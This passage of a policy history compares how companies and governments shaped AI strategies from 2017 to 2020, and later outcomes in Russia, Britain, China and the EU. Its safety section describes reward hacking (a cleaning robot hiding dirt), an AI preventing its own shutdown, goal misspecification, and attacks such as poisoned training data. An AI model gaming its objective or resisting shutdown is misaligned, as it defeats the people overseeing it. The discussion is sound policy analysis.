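IBM went further in January 2020 with *Precision Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, by Ryan Hagemann, who had answered the 2016 consultation for the Niskanen Center before joining IBM, and Jean-Marc Leclerc. The paper proposed stricter rules for riskier uses. Companies that build or run AI systems would appoint an official responsible for AI ethics, tell people when they were dealing with AI, explain its decisions and test it for bias. IBM opposed a single blanket rule as firmly as the others did, but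 it came closer than the others to proposing AI-specific duties for itself.

### Google's case for self-regulation

Google's *Perspectives on Issues in AI Governance* (January 2019) set out five areas in which Google thought governments should clarify what they expected of companies. The paper did not include a request for research money.

Google argued that the standard for explaining a decision made by software should depend on the stakes. Unlike a diner given a bad table by a restaurant's software, a prisoner whose parole depends on software can't go somewhere else. Google wanted governments to collect good examples of explanations and set minimum standards for each sector. It also asked them which definition of fairness they preferred. A lender can approve two groups at the same rate or in proportion to how often each repays, but it can't do both if the groups repay at different rates.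 Google was right that a private company shouldn't have to choose a definition alone.

The third area was safety, where Google suggested certification marks that companies would mostly award themselves after a self-assessment. The fourth was human involvement. Google thought people should always decide guilt and punishment in criminal trials, but warned that a human reviewer is often a weaker safeguard than it appears. There are usually too many decisions to check them all, so reviewers see only the ones the software is unsure about and miss its confident mistakes.

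The fifth was liability, on which Google was most protective of itself. The European Commission was reviewing its liability law, and two ideas under discussion worried Google. Under strict liability, an injured person doesn't have to prove that anyone was at fault. Google said this could make a firm pay for problems it had no way of knowing about. Under joint liability, an injured person can collect the full damages from any one of the companies involved. Google argued that this would let small suppliers grow careless, because plaintiffs would go after the biggest company. That argument is reasonable, but it also served Google's interests, since Google would often be the biggest company. Google preferred rules for particular sectors, perhaps with caps on damages, and in some cases compulsory insurance.

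All five areas rest on the claim that self-regulation and co-regulation (rules that companies and public bodies develop together) would be enough "in the vast majority of instances," within the limits of existing law. Google said these methods had so far been largely successful, but mostly supported this with descriptions of its own practices. The public record contained contrary evidence. In a letter for a December 2017 U.S. Senate hearing, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, complained that several states used secret commercial software in criminal cases and that defendants had no way to challenge it. Google also opposed letting a machine decide guilt or sentences, but EPIC's complaint was that existing law and company self-restraint had already let software too close to those decisions.

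Google did admit an exception for uses that could do irreversible harm on a new scale, such as a new kind of weapon or surveillance that ended anonymity in a crowd. It wrote that leaving decisions about such uses to companies would be "undemocratic" and that governments should make them. The exception is more useful than the general claim because it gives a test based on how large the possible harm is and whether anyone could undo it. Google applied the test to weapons and surveillance, but a government could also apply it, as worded, to a very capable AI system.

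### Subsidy without rules

Critics of ITI's 2017 principles complained that the companies wanted public money without public supervision. The technology site Gizmodo called the principles self-serving, doubted that ITI's members needed financial help, and found it revealing that ITI had not made funding for AI safety one of its principles. Flood (2017), in *Washington told 'No AI regulation' by big IT vendors*, objected that the companies wanted government support while keeping their source code from officials.

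Patrick Lin, an ethicist at California Polytechnic State University, told Gizmodo that self-regulation amounted to "letting the fox guard the henhouse." He said that promises by ITI's members would not bind start-ups outside the association or amateurs working in a basement. But he also thought that early regulation could commit to the wrong standards, and that self-regulation might be better than uninformed rules. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, told the site that regulation would be necessary eventually but that researchers should first work out what good regulation looked like. Thompson, in *Regulating the Robots*, argued for acting early because people might struggle to regain control of a machine that pursued its objective by means its programmers never intended.

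ITI's president, Dean Garfield, answered that the industry had learned from earlier arguments about technology, when its instinct was to "put our heads down and do our work." This time it wanted to take part, he told Axios in *Tech companies pledge to use artificial intelligence responsibly*. The principles committed members to preventing predictable misuse and finding a reasonable way to assign responsibility for decisions made by machines. In his letter for the same Senate hearing, Garfield called them "a conversation catalyst." EPIC's letter, printed directly after his, said that "Congress must regulate AI." Garfield had answered the charge that the industry was indifferent, but not Lin's criticism, because neither the principles nor his letter proposed a penalty for members that violated them.

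"Subsidy without rules" is a roughly fair description of the 2017 principles, but ITI's position on safety funding changed within a year. In its 2018 reply, ITI asked government to invest more in research on the accountability, safety, fairness and privacy of AI.

The charge fits Intel's 2019 paper less well, because the paper also asked for a federal privacy law, a stronger Federal Trade Commission and wider anti-discrimination law. These rules would have cost Intel less than they would have cost its customers, however, since a chipmaker holds far less personal data than Google or Facebook. Research grants subsidize companies mostly indirectly. The money goes largely to universities and laboratories, and companies benefit later, when they hire the graduates and use the results. The request for government to buy AI would have paid Intel and its customers most directly.

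### Computing power and chips

Nobody on this list asked for a public computing facility where university researchers could train large models, or for money to build chip factories in the United States. The government was ahead of its advisers on computing. The Associated Press reported that the February 2019 order told agencies to make both data and computing resources more available. A month later, Intel said it was building on the order but, of the two, asked only for data.

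Others came closer to asking government to provide computing power. Amazon recommended commercial cloud services, and Microsoft wanted shared testing environments. ITI had suggested in 2017 that partnerships broaden access to the resources AI development requires, which would include computing power, but it didn't propose that government provide any. Self-interest may explain some of this, since Amazon, Microsoft and Google all rent out computing power and a public facility could have competed with them. It doesn't explain Intel's position, since Intel could have sold chips to such a facility.

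A more likely reason is that the companies thought data was the scarce resource. Intel wrote that more data generally makes a system more "intelligent," and ITI called data the gasoline of AI engines. There was evidence against this view. *AI and Compute*, by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, published by OpenAI in May 2018, found that the computing power used in the largest training runs had been doubling every three to four months since 2012. At that rate, universities would soon be unable to afford the most important experiments, and a request for public computing would have looked farsighted.

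The omission of chips is more surprising. In his editorial, Krzanich presented the 1980s partnership between government and the semiconductor industry as the model for AI policy, but he didn't ask for a new partnership on semiconductors, and neither did Intel in 2019. Intel may have made that case elsewhere, so its AI papers are weak evidence of what it wanted overall. They do suggest that it did not yet regard where chips were made as part of AI strategy. Congress approved funding for American chip factories in 2022.

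The table compares Intel's 2019 paper, ITI's 2017 and 2018 texts, the 2018 replies from Microsoft and Amazon, Google's 2019 paper and IBM's 2020 proposal.

| Who asked | Request | Form it took |
|---|---|---|
| All | A continuing role for companies in AI policy | Partnerships or regular meetings (Intel, ITI, Microsoft, Amazon); joint work on guidance and standards (Google, IBM) |
| All | Limits on regulation | Caution before new laws (Intel, ITI); existing law plus self-regulation (Google); enforcement after the fact (Microsoft); privacy policy that doesn't hamper research (Amazon); rules that vary with risk (IBM) |
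| Some | More federal research money | Intel, ITI, Microsoft |
| Some | Open government data | Intel, ITI, Microsoft |
| Some | Government purchase or use of AI and cloud services | Intel, Microsoft, Amazon |
| Some | A national privacy law | Intel, ITI |
| Some | Protection of source code from government demands | Intel, ITI |
| Some | Benefits and national service for displaced workers | Intel |
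| Some | Narrow export controls | Intel |
| Some | Caps on liability in some sectors | Google |
| Some | A duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI | IBM |
| None | Public computing facilities for researchers | Nearest: Amazon's case for commercial cloud |
| None | Money for American chip factories | Nearest: Krzanich's praise for the 1980s chip partnership |
| None | A new AI regulator, or government approval of AI systems in general before release | Nearest: Google's self-awarded safety marks |

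## 2017 to 2020: strategies that companies wrote or shaped outside the United States

American companies made recommendations that their government could ignore, while companies in Russia, Britain and the European Union were more directly involved in developing the official strategies. China is a useful comparison because its officials wrote the plan themselves and then told companies which parts to lead.

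### Russia: a strategy written by a bank

In February 2019 President Vladimir Putin instructed his government to prepare an AI strategy running to 2030, and officials assigned the drafting to Sberbank, the country's largest bank. The finance ministry owns half of the bank, according to Gateway House, an Indian think tank. Other companies reportedly contributed, including the search company Yandex, the internet group Mail.ru and the oil producer Gazprom Neft. Putin approved the strategy by decree on October 10, 2019.

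*Russia's Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Petrella, Miller and Cooper, 2020) traces two later documents to Sberbank as well: a "roadmap" that divided spending among branches of AI such as computer vision, and a federal project that set budgets and yearly targets. Rostec, the state defense conglomerate, drafted the equivalent plan for 5G telephone networks, and Rosatom, the state nuclear company, drafted the one for quantum computing. Rostec's subsidiaries applied to write six of these plans, but none applied to write the one for AI.

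Choosing a bank made some sense. Sberbank had a software subsidiary with 11,500 employees, and many Russians credited the bank's chief executive, German Gref, with using technology to modernize a slow Soviet-era institution. Gref was also a former economy minister whom Putin trusted. Petrella and colleagues suggest that some Kremlin officials may also have wanted to keep AI spending away from the military and the security services.

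Yandex was the obvious author on technical grounds. It was Russia's largest technology company, its assistant Alice had 77 percent of the Russian voice assistant market, and its test cars had driven two million miles autonomously by February 2020. But it was private, with a Dutch parent company, and Putin had insinuated that the Americans on its board were agents of foreign influence. A 2019 bill in parliament would have capped foreign ownership of important internet companies at 20 percent. That November, Yandex agreed to a new foundation that would represent the Kremlin's interests, with two board seats and the power to block large share sales, and the bill was dropped. By then much of the planning was over, and Yandex had not applied to write any of the technology plans.

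Sberbank kept its influence after Putin signed the strategy. According to *Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), by Russia's Ministry of Economic Development, Gref and the economy minister would jointly chair the government's AI subcommittee, whose tasks included helping to carry out the roadmap that Gref's bank was preparing. In February 2020 the roadmap's planned cost was 244 billion rubles ($3.8 billion). Sberbank offered 112 billion of that, but it would spend almost 55 billion on AI for its own business, and the government would count this toward the national total. Petrella and colleagues think the bank would probably have paid for this internal modernization anyway, though it made up more than a fifth of the program.

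### What Sberbank promised for 2024 and 2030

In *Sneak Preview*, Samuel Bendett (2019), an analyst of Russian military technology, described the draft strategy that Putin received in the summer of 2019. In the draft, Sberbank wanted at least half of Russian schools to use AI to tailor lessons to each child, and wanted AI specialists to earn as much as their counterparts in the ten leading countries. Researchers at the Russian Academy of Sciences complained that the drafters had defined artificial intelligence incorrectly. Bendett noted that private companies had a small role.

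The signed version was vaguer. The President of the Russian Federation's *National Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) has plenty of deadlines but almost no numbers, apart from estimates borrowed from unnamed experts, such as a world market for AI products of almost $140 billion by 2024. Petrella and colleagues describe a goal of raising Russia's share of that market from 0.2 to 1.8 percent by 2024, but the decree itself refers only to "a significant share." The main deadlines were these:

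| Area | By 2024 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and computing | New data centers; Russian microprocessors as fast and energy-efficient as foreign ones | Russian chips in wide use at home and abroad, and data centers that run on them |
| Software | Russian open-source AI libraries in use around the world | Russian developers among the leaders of the global market |
| People | Many more specialists, with pay and conditions that make them want to work in Russia | No shortage of specialists, and universities among the best in the world |
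| Data | Public datasets available to Russian organizations | Enough public data for every urgent task in AI |
| Law | The legal conditions needed to carry out the strategy | Flexible rules that protect the public and encourage AI |

The federal project of August 2020 added some numerical targets. Universities would train 4,241 AI specialists a year by 2024, up from 650, and Russians would publish 90 papers a year at AI conferences, up from 33.

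Sberbank's drafters went further than anyone who advised Washington by making the creation of general AI an aim of government-funded basic research. They gave no date, called the problem complex, and acknowledged in a single sentence that solving it might have bad consequences as well as good ones.

### What Russia had by 2026

The plan for the federal project first included 90.5 billion rubles of federal funds through 2024. After the pandemic squeezed the budget, the government approved the project with 29.4 billion. A month later officials proposed 16.5 billion for 2021 to 2023. Sberbank had written the strategy and the spending plan, and its chief executive helped to run the committee, but the project had still lost two-thirds of its planned federal funding by the time it was approved.

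Within two months of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Bendett (2022), in *Russia’s Artificial Intelligence Boom May Not Survive the War*, described a massive effect from sanctions and the departure of skilled workers, and warned that it might last for years, as it has. The strategy's clearest failure is in chips, where the 2024 target was parity with the rest of the world. Kontur's *Russia’s AI industry fuels the war*, from a Ukrainian think tank with an obvious interest in the subject, reports that smuggled microelectronics cost twice as much as before the war and notes that Russia cannot buy the lithography machines needed to make the most advanced chips. The country's best supercomputers date from before the heaviest sanctions and run on American Nvidia and AMD parts, according to 凤凰网's *消失的大国* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal. Sberbank and Yandex did build the data centers that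 the strategy called for, but with the foreign chips it was supposed to replace.

The targets for attracting specialists did little better. The strategy aimed to bring specialists home and recruit foreigners, but the war drove skilled workers out of Russia. Yandex's founder, Arkady Volozh, set up a new company, Nebius, in the Netherlands, and in 2025 it signed a multibillion-dollar deal to supply Microsoft with computing power for AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that no company based in Russia could have won that contract, partly because of sanctions and partly because no global firm wants Russian agencies near its data. Mail.ru, which helped with the strategy and is now called VK, stayed in Russia with state support and little competition. Its shares have lost more than 80 percent of their value in five years.

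Russian AI has done better at home. Anton Frolov, who runs generative AI at Sberbank, estimates that Russian models are about six months behind Chinese ones and perhaps 12 behind the best American ones, and blames the lack of chips, as Фещук (2026) reported in *В Сбербанке сообщили о темпах и основных векторах развития ИИ-моделей в России*. Frolov has a product to defend, so the true gap may be wider. But Russians do use Russian AI. Yandex's browser, which includes the Alice assistant, has 71 million monthly users, in part because sanctions drove out Western rivals. The strategy listed "technological sovereignty" among its principles, and Russia has achieved a version of it in software, mostly because it was cut off.

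Sberbank, now called Sber, plans to invest 350 billion rubles in AI in 2026, according to *Sber, 2027-2029 stratejisinde yapay zekaya öncelik vererek öncü rol hedefliyor* (2026), from the Turkish news site Haberler. That exceeds the roadmap's planned cost for all five years, though rubles buy less than they did in 2020. Some of the money will now go to repairs, because Ukrainian drones hit Sber and Yandex data centers in October 2026. The affected sites account for roughly 11 percent of national capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026).

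The legal targets were easier to reach because they needed no foreign parts. An alliance of companies that Gref announced in 2019 lobbied successfully for "regulatory sandboxes," which let firms test new technology under relaxed rules and became available in January 2021. Russia's first federal AI law did not come into force until September 1, 2026, according to the Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling*, with stricter rules on which models count as "sovereign" to follow in March 2027.

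At a conference on November 26, 2026, Putin proposed extending the strategy to 2036. He also said that shortages of electricity and components had become a bottleneck in the global race, as quoted by the state news site Вести.ru in *Путин обозначил барьеры для развития ИИ*.

It would be unfair to fault Sberbank for not predicting a war that Russia's president started. But Russia's dependence on foreign chips was visible in 2020, when Petrella and colleagues wrote that the country would go on relying on American, Taiwanese and South Korean hardware. Sberbank's drafters had seen it too, which is why they included chips in the strategy. On this point they were ahead of Intel, which never asked for chip factories in its own AI papers. Their timetable, however, was badly wrong, because even without a war, five years was never enough for a country with a small electronics industry to match the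 world's best processors.

### Britain: a review with a company chief executive as co-author

The review that Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti delivered in October 2017 was more modest and more useful. Hall was a professor at Southampton, and Pesenti was chief executive of BenevolentTech, the technology arm of the drug-discovery company BenevolentAI. Pesenti left to run AI at Facebook a few months later.

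"Growing the Artificial Intelligence Industry in the UK" (2017) took its headline forecast from the consulting firm Accenture, which estimated that AI could add £630 billion to the British economy by 2035 by raising annual growth from 2.5 to 3.9 percent. Nine years remain, but apart from the rebound after the pandemic, British growth has stayed below even 2.5 percent.

Their 18 recommendations were mostly small and specific, and usually named who should act. Hall and Pesenti wanted an industry-funded master's program starting with 300 students, at least 200 extra PhD places, one-year conversion courses for graduates of other subjects, and a national AI council. They also proposed data trusts, which are agreed frameworks for sharing data safely between organizations. They wanted the right to read published research to include, by default, the right to mine it, or analyze it in bulk with software.

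The government responded with the Sector Deal in April 2018. Ministers announced up to £950 million of support, although about £340 million of that came from existing budgets and the rest included contributions from companies and universities.

The skills recommendations fared best. In 2019 the government funded 16 doctoral training centers for about 1,000 students and announced 2,500 places on conversion courses, far more than Hall and Pesenti had asked for. This was probably worth doing, since the graduates would have been employable even if AI had stalled. But it may not have been enough. In December 2020 a House of Lords committee reviewing progress complained, in a report subtitled *No Room for Complacency*, that the government was too slow to prepare the wider workforce.

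Ministers appointed the council in 2019 and let it lapse in 2023. Data trusts had three pilots, on the illegal wildlife trade, food waste and city services in Greenwich, but never became the normal way to share data.

In 2017, Hall and Pesenti's recommendation on text mining looked like a technical favor to researchers. In 2022 the UK government went much further and proposed letting anyone mine copyrighted work for any purpose, but it dropped the plan in 2023 after musicians and publishers objected. By then companies were training chatbots on enormous quantities of text, and permission to mine it had become one of the most valuable concessions a government could make to the industry. A new proposal in December 2024, which would have let rights holders opt out, met the same opposition. Hall and Pesenti were right that access to text would matter, but they seem not to have foreseen how much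 it would matter or who would object.

They also recommended that research bodies pool their demand for computing power and negotiate as a group. None of the American companies had treated computing power as a job for government. The idea was sensible, but pooling demand does little when a country has little computing capacity. In March 2023 an independent review for the government found that Britain had 1.3 percent of the world's supercomputing capacity and no machine in the top 25.

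### China: a state plan with companies assigned to it

Chinese officials drafted the State Council's plan of July 2017, with advice from academics and others. Unlike Putin's decree, it set numerical targets for the size of the industry. The "core" AI industry was to exceed 150 billion yuan in 2020, 400 billion in 2025 and 1 trillion (about $140 billion) in 2030. The wider industries that use AI were to reach 1 trillion, 5 trillion and 10 trillion yuan in the same years.

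Companies became involved four months later, when the science ministry gave each of four firms a field to lead. Baidu's was self-driving cars, Alibaba's was city management, Tencent's was medical imaging and iFlytek's was speech. SenseTime joined them in 2018 to lead computer vision.

By the official count, China is far ahead of schedule. In January 2026 the industry ministry put the core AI industry above 1.2 trillion yuan for 2025, three times that year's target and already past the 2030 target. The figure warrants some skepticism, because the plan didn't precisely define the core industry and the official figure for 2023 was 578 billion, which implies the industry doubled in two years. Some of that growth is real, and some may come from officials counting more companies as AI companies. Even if the true figure were half as large, China would still have met its 2025 target.

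The choice of companies aged less well than the totals. Baidu does run driverless taxis, but the firm that made Chinese AI famous in 2025 was DeepSeek, a hedge fund offshoot that did not exist when the ministry made its list. The plan may still have helped DeepSeek indirectly. The 凤凰网 article credits the firm's rise in part to China's data centers, power lines and engineering workforce. It compares training a leading model to building a high-speed railway, because both require an industrial country as well as researchers.

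### The European Union: 33 recommendations and two very different results

The Commission's expert group published 33 policy and investment recommendations on June 26, 2019. Despite the quarrel over red lines in its earlier ethics guidelines, the group asked governments to ban AI-enabled mass scoring of individuals. It also suggested requiring anyone who deploys an AI system to disclose that it is AI where people might take it for a human, and making assessments compulsory for some private systems that significantly affect people's lives. In companies' favor, the group warned against unnecessarily prescriptive rules, wanted regulation in proportion to risk, and supported sandboxes like the ones Russia later adopted.

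Each of these has a counterpart in the AI Act of 2024, which bans social scoring, requires that people be told when they are talking to a chatbot, puts the heaviest duties on high-risk uses and obliges member states to set up sandboxes. The Act's rules for general-purpose models have no counterpart in the 2019 list, because EU lawmakers added them after chatbots had arrived.

The group's share of the credit is harder to judge. In July 2019, three weeks after the recommendations came out, Ursula von der Leyen promised AI legislation within her first 100 days as Commission president. She is unlikely to have got the idea from such a recent report. The group more likely influenced the legislation's content, since its members had already worked out which uses worried people most and which duties large companies could accept. Even so, the duties have been slow to take effect, and in November 2025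 the Commission proposed postponing those for high-risk systems.

The Commission had set its AI investment goal in 2018, before the group met. The goal was €20 billion of public and private investment by the end of 2020, and €20 billion a year over the following decade. The group endorsed the goal and recommended ways to reach it, including testing facilities where companies could try products in realistic conditions.

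The European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, found in May 2024 that the Commission had raised its own research spending as planned but had not drawn in more private money than usual. The targets had not changed since 2018, there was no proper system for tracking them, and it was unclear how much each member state should contribute. The gap in AI investment between the EU and the United States had more than doubled between 2018 and 2020, leaving the EU more than €10 billion behind. The testing facilities had also started late. Four of them opened in 2023, four years after the group asked for them, and the market had changed greatly by then.

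The Commission could draft a law on its own initiative and negotiate it with the European Parliament and the member states, but neither it nor the executives on its panel could order investors to put money into European AI companies.

### Whether company authorship helped

Having more influence over a national strategy did not lead to better forecasts. Sberbank and the British review took their economic projections from outside consultants and experts, as ITI had in 2017. The Chinese officials' figures were the most accurate by official statistics, but they were targets, and the government that set them also compiles the statistics. Sberbank had more control over its country's strategy than any other company covered here, but its most exact technical prediction, about chips, was the furthest from what happened.

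Whether governments carried out a recommendation depended more on what it involved than on who wrote it. They delivered cheap measures that one ministry could handle, such as British PhD places and Russian regulatory sandboxes. They struggled where another industry stood to lose, as with text mining, or where success depended on foreign suppliers or private investors. Closeness to power didn't protect a recommendation from finance ministry cuts. Gref's federal project lost most of its money in the pandemic, while two outsiders in Britain got more training places than they had asked for.

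Four cases are too few to separate the effect of who wrote a strategy from other factors. China is far richer than Russia, makes far more electronics, and was not under the same sanctions. If Chinese officials and Sberbank had swapped plans in 2019, the results in 2026 would probably be much the same.

Who wrote a strategy made more difference to who benefited from it. Sberbank got the government to count the bank's own modernization as national investment. China's ministry chose its champions, and some of them gained a head start in fields that the state would pay to develop. Hall and Pesenti asked mostly for more graduates, whom any British employer could hire, including competitors of the company Pesenti ran.

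## 2017 to 2020: what the documents said and left out about AI safety

Seven of the nine main texts cover accidents, human control or misuse, though companies and governments gave most of their pages to money, data, skills and regulation. Google and the American government each explained how a system can end up with the wrong objective. But the documents hardly ever gave anyone a duty to act on these risks, or money to do so.

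Five of the nine documents have already been discussed: Intel's papers of 2017 and 2019, ITI's principles, Google's paper and the strategy that Sberbank drafted for Russia. Two more are American research plans, NITRD's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* from October 2016 and its update, the National Science & Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019). The last two are the *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), by the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, and the final guidelines of April 2019. A dash in the table means that the document has no separate recommendation or passage on the subject.

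| Text | Bias and privacy | Accidents | Human control | Misuse | Misalignment | General AI | Duty or money for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US plan, 2016 | Both | Conditions nobody tested | Safe, controlled operation before wide use | Attacks on AI systems | Goals that differ from the programmer's | Decades away; research on self-improving systems | A research priority without a sum |
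| Intel, 2017 | Both, at length | – | – | – | – | – | Companies show regulators their processes |
| ITI, 2017 | Both | Duty to design safe systems | Safeguards that keep people in control | Pledge to prevent predictable misuse | – | – | A pledge without penalties |
| EU draft, 2018 | Both | Robustness and safety | More oversight for more autonomous systems | Scoring of citizens, hidden AI, weapons | Only in self-improving general AI | A section on longer-term concerns | Voluntary |
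| Google, 2019 | Mostly bias | Cleaning robot, robot barista | People decide criminal cases | Tests for withholding technology | The cleaning robot | – | Certificates, mostly self-awarded |
| Intel, 2019 | Both, with a privacy law | – | – | – | – | – | Safeguards for sensitive government uses |
| EU final, 2019 | Both | One of seven requirements | One of seven requirements | Concerns, no longer red lines | – | A footnote recording disagreement | Voluntary |
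| US plan, 2019 | Both | As in 2016, with more on robustness | As in 2016, with containment | Attacks, in more detail | As in 2016 | As in 2016 | Three programs, all on attacks |
| Russia, 2019 | Both | General aim of reducing harm | Limits on decisions by software | Principle against deliberate harm | – | A research goal, with one sentence on harm | General principles |

The criticism that safety was nearly absent fits Intel best. MeriTalk's *Intel Pitches National AI Strategy* lists the four pillars of the 2019 plan, and safety isn't one of them. When Rao, the vice president in charge of Intel's AI products, introduced the 2017 paper, he singled out discrimination by algorithms as a harm. That harm was real and already happening, but preventing it doesn't prevent other failures, such as a driverless car that detects people of every skin color equally well but brakes too late.

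The "safety and controllability" clause in ITI's 2017 principles, which MacRumors reported, went further than anything in Intel's papers. ITI's members accepted that autonomous systems need safeguards that let people control them, adapted to the setting in which each system works. But ITI didn't explain what counts as control or who would check for it. A stop button is probably enough for a factory robot, but it may not be enough for software that loses points whenever somebody presses it, because the software would score higher by preventing the press.

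A year later the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) told officials that standards for evaluating AI should be specific to a sector and an application, and should not "limit the pace of AI innovation." ITI could have cited the second condition to object to any control standard that made a developer wait before release. An application-specific standard, like the rules on uses that Intel preferred, would not easily fit a general-purpose model.

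### Google's cleaning robot

The safety chapter of Google's *Perspectives on Issues in AI Governance* gives the best account of accidents in any of the industry papers. Its checklist for developers begins with the objective. Engineers often can't measure what they want, so they train a system to maximize something close to it. Google's example is a robot told to remove visible dirt as fast as possible, which might sweep the dirt under the carpet or throw away every dirty object it sees. This is reward hacking, although Google didn't use the term.

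The checklist also includes a robot barista that throws the cup because that is the quickest way to deliver coffee, and models trained on data that no longer match the world. Google referred readers to a 2018 article by DeepMind's safety researchers for a more technical version. Officials thus received, through a paper from DeepMind's sister company, research that DeepMind had left out of its own letter to the White House two and a half years earlier.

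Google's main proposal for government was a system of safety certificates like the CE marks on electrical products in Europe. It gave the example of a biometric smart lock, which a company would test on a representative sample of people before certifying it. Companies would assess their own products, except in sectors with their own procedures, such as medical devices. Existing regulators could later ask for documents and carry out checks if they had concerns.

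The certificate suits the lock, because a company can test on enough people whether it opens for the owner and stays shut for everyone else. It doesn't suit the cleaning robot, because a maker that chose the wrong objective for training will probably use the same one for the test. If that objective is to remove visible dirt, a robot that hides dirt under the carpet will pass. An outside examiner might check under the carpet, but in Google's scheme the examiner comes only after someone raises a concern, and a customer who sees a clean floor has no obvious reason to raise one.

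CE marks also rest on long experience. Engineers know how a kettle can hurt someone and have written standards to prevent it. Nobody had a comparable list of hazards for learning systems in 2019, and Google admitted in the same chapter that it is hard to predict everything a system might do.

Google had better remedies than the certificate. It suggested that governments could require physical robots to stay within preset limits unless the user agrees otherwise, which would stop the barista from throwing cups whatever its objective was. It recommended trying systems in simulation first and having testers attack them. It also described eight safeguards it used when it let AI control the cooling of its data centers, including a second check on every action before it took effect, an automatic return to a neutral state if the AI broke a safety limit, and a human override that was always available.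 Google presented these safeguards as an example of good practice, but they would have matched the problem much more closely as a required standard for any AI that runs dangerous equipment.

Google was right to want precautions in proportion to the possible damage, since outside inspection of every household robot would have cost more than it saved. But its scheme did not automatically require stricter examination of more capable systems. Google thought the right decision might be not to release an application that posed severe dangers without a reliable defense, and it left that decision to the developer.

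Google's discussion of switching AI systems off has a similar limit. Google thought consumers should always be able to avoid an AI service. It wanted businesses to have backup plans and an approval process for shutdowns, since turning off a monitoring system could endanger the public. These are sensible points about the people who operate the switch. But Google didn't consider a system that acts to keep itself running, even though researchers at DeepMind and Oxford had published on that problem in 2016.

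### The federal plans of 2016 and 2019

The 2016 *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* makes safety and security one of its seven research strategies and describes the problem well. It notes that AI systems meet conditions nobody tested, keep learning after release and depend on people who behave unpredictably. It also describes misalignment, which it calls "goal misspecification," and traces it to the difficulty of turning human goals into computer instructions. A footnote refers readers to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and to a survey of responses to catastrophic risk from general AI.

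NITRD's plan was also more careful about timing than the White House report of the same month, which claimed an expert consensus. It said most researchers thought general AI was decades away, but there was "no general consensus."

The strategy ends with a paragraph on the long-term safety of software that may one day rewrite itself without human programmers. The paragraph lists four subjects for research: monitors that check whether the software still serves its designers' original goals, ways to confine it during testing, methods for it to infer what its users value, and values that it provably can't alter.

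In June 2019, under a president from the other party, the National Science & Technology Council reprinted the long-term paragraph word for word, along with the passage on goal misspecification. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, signed the covering letter and explained the decision in general terms. Officials had received nearly 50 replies to their request for comments, and nobody had asked to remove any of the seven strategies. The text stayed because nobody objected to it, which is weak evidence that anybody in government was working on it.

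The new material comes before the old and is mostly about attacks on AI systems. By 2019 researchers had shown that an attacker could make a system do the wrong thing with a doctored input, teach it the wrong thing with poisoned training data, or get it to reveal private data it had learned from. The new text acknowledges that solutions "remain elusive." It also calls for ways to contain AI and to measure the safety of "increasingly powerful systems."

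However, the money went to protecting AI systems from people trying to corrupt or deceive them. The council listed two such programs that IARPA, the research agency of the intelligence services, had announced in December 2018, and one that DARPA had announced in February 2019. It listed no program on inferring users' values or on confinement. For self-driving cars, it pointed to voluntary safety self-assessments, which 14 companies had published by May 2019. It made no recommendations on regulation because it had limited the plan to research.

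### How the European experts lost their section on longer-term risks

The European draft, published on December 18, 2018, was bolder. Its list of "critical concerns" included identifying people without their consent, AI that hides what it is, scoring of citizens, and autonomous weapons. The last item, "potential longer-term concerns," said that some scenarios might be very improbable but very harmful, and called for spending to reduce uncertainty about them. A footnote gave the example of a general AI that builds more powerful successors. It might "lose alignment with human values" even if its designers had carefully put those values in.

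The draft also records that the subject was "highly controversial" within the group, which hadn't agreed on how much concern it deserved. The public could comment until February 1, 2019. The group cut nearly all of the draft's discussion of the subject, including the warning about lost alignment, from the final guidelines, which came out on April 8. AlgorithmWatch found only a hint of it in a footnote, saying that some members thought strong AI and superintelligence could be long-term risks and many others thought that unrealistic.

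Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the group, blamed industry. The group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to propose red lines. After the two held several workshops, company representatives pressed to remove the term "red lines." In slides published by the European Parliament, Metzinger called the guidelines "strongly industry-dominated" and "short-sighted," and listed general AI among the questions they left unsolved. He accused companies of "ethics-washing," which he defined as organizing debates about ethics to delay, avoid or replace regulation. Only four of the 52 members were philosophers. AlgorithmWatch counted 26 from industry, including lobby associations as well as companies.

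The industry's side is harder to document because Digitaleurope wouldn't discuss the complaint. AlgorithmWatch reported that the association saw little need for stricter laws. Google, which had a seat in the group, had suggested in January that governments might identify "red-line areas" where a person must be involved. The industry may therefore have objected less to limits themselves than to a panel of experts declaring some of them non-negotiable in a voluntary document. That position is respectable, since bans are normally a matter for legislators, but it would be more persuasive if the same companies had been asking legislators for bans.

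Metzinger's explanation fits the red lines better than the longer-term section. Two members, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to resign if that section stayed, and both were academics who worked on the ethics of AI. Floridi had recently agreed to join an ethics board at Google, but his dispute with Metzinger was between two philosophers.

Experts outside the group were also divided. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Häggström (2019) shared Metzinger's disappointment. He is a Swedish mathematician who had helped Metzinger with passages that the group didn't use. CSER, a Cambridge center that studies risks to human survival, had strong reason to protest the loss of that section, but it announced the guidelines without complaint and reported that many people in AI ethics had welcomed them. Its co-founder Jaan Tallinn had been a member of the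 group, which two CSER researchers had advised.

Metzinger himself conceded that the scenarios were very unlikely, so the disagreement was over whether a practical guide should include an improbable risk with enormous consequences. The draft made it easy to argue for leaving the risk out. It grouped loss of alignment with conscious machines and machines with their own morality, called all three speculative, and added that the alignment problem did not yet apply to current AI. A reader who thought machine consciousness was silly could dismiss the whole section. The draft did not include the cleaning robot example, which would have been much harder to dismiss.

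According to Häggström, Metzinger called the guidelines "a compromise of which I am not proud" but also thought they were the best in the world on the subject.

### What was already in print

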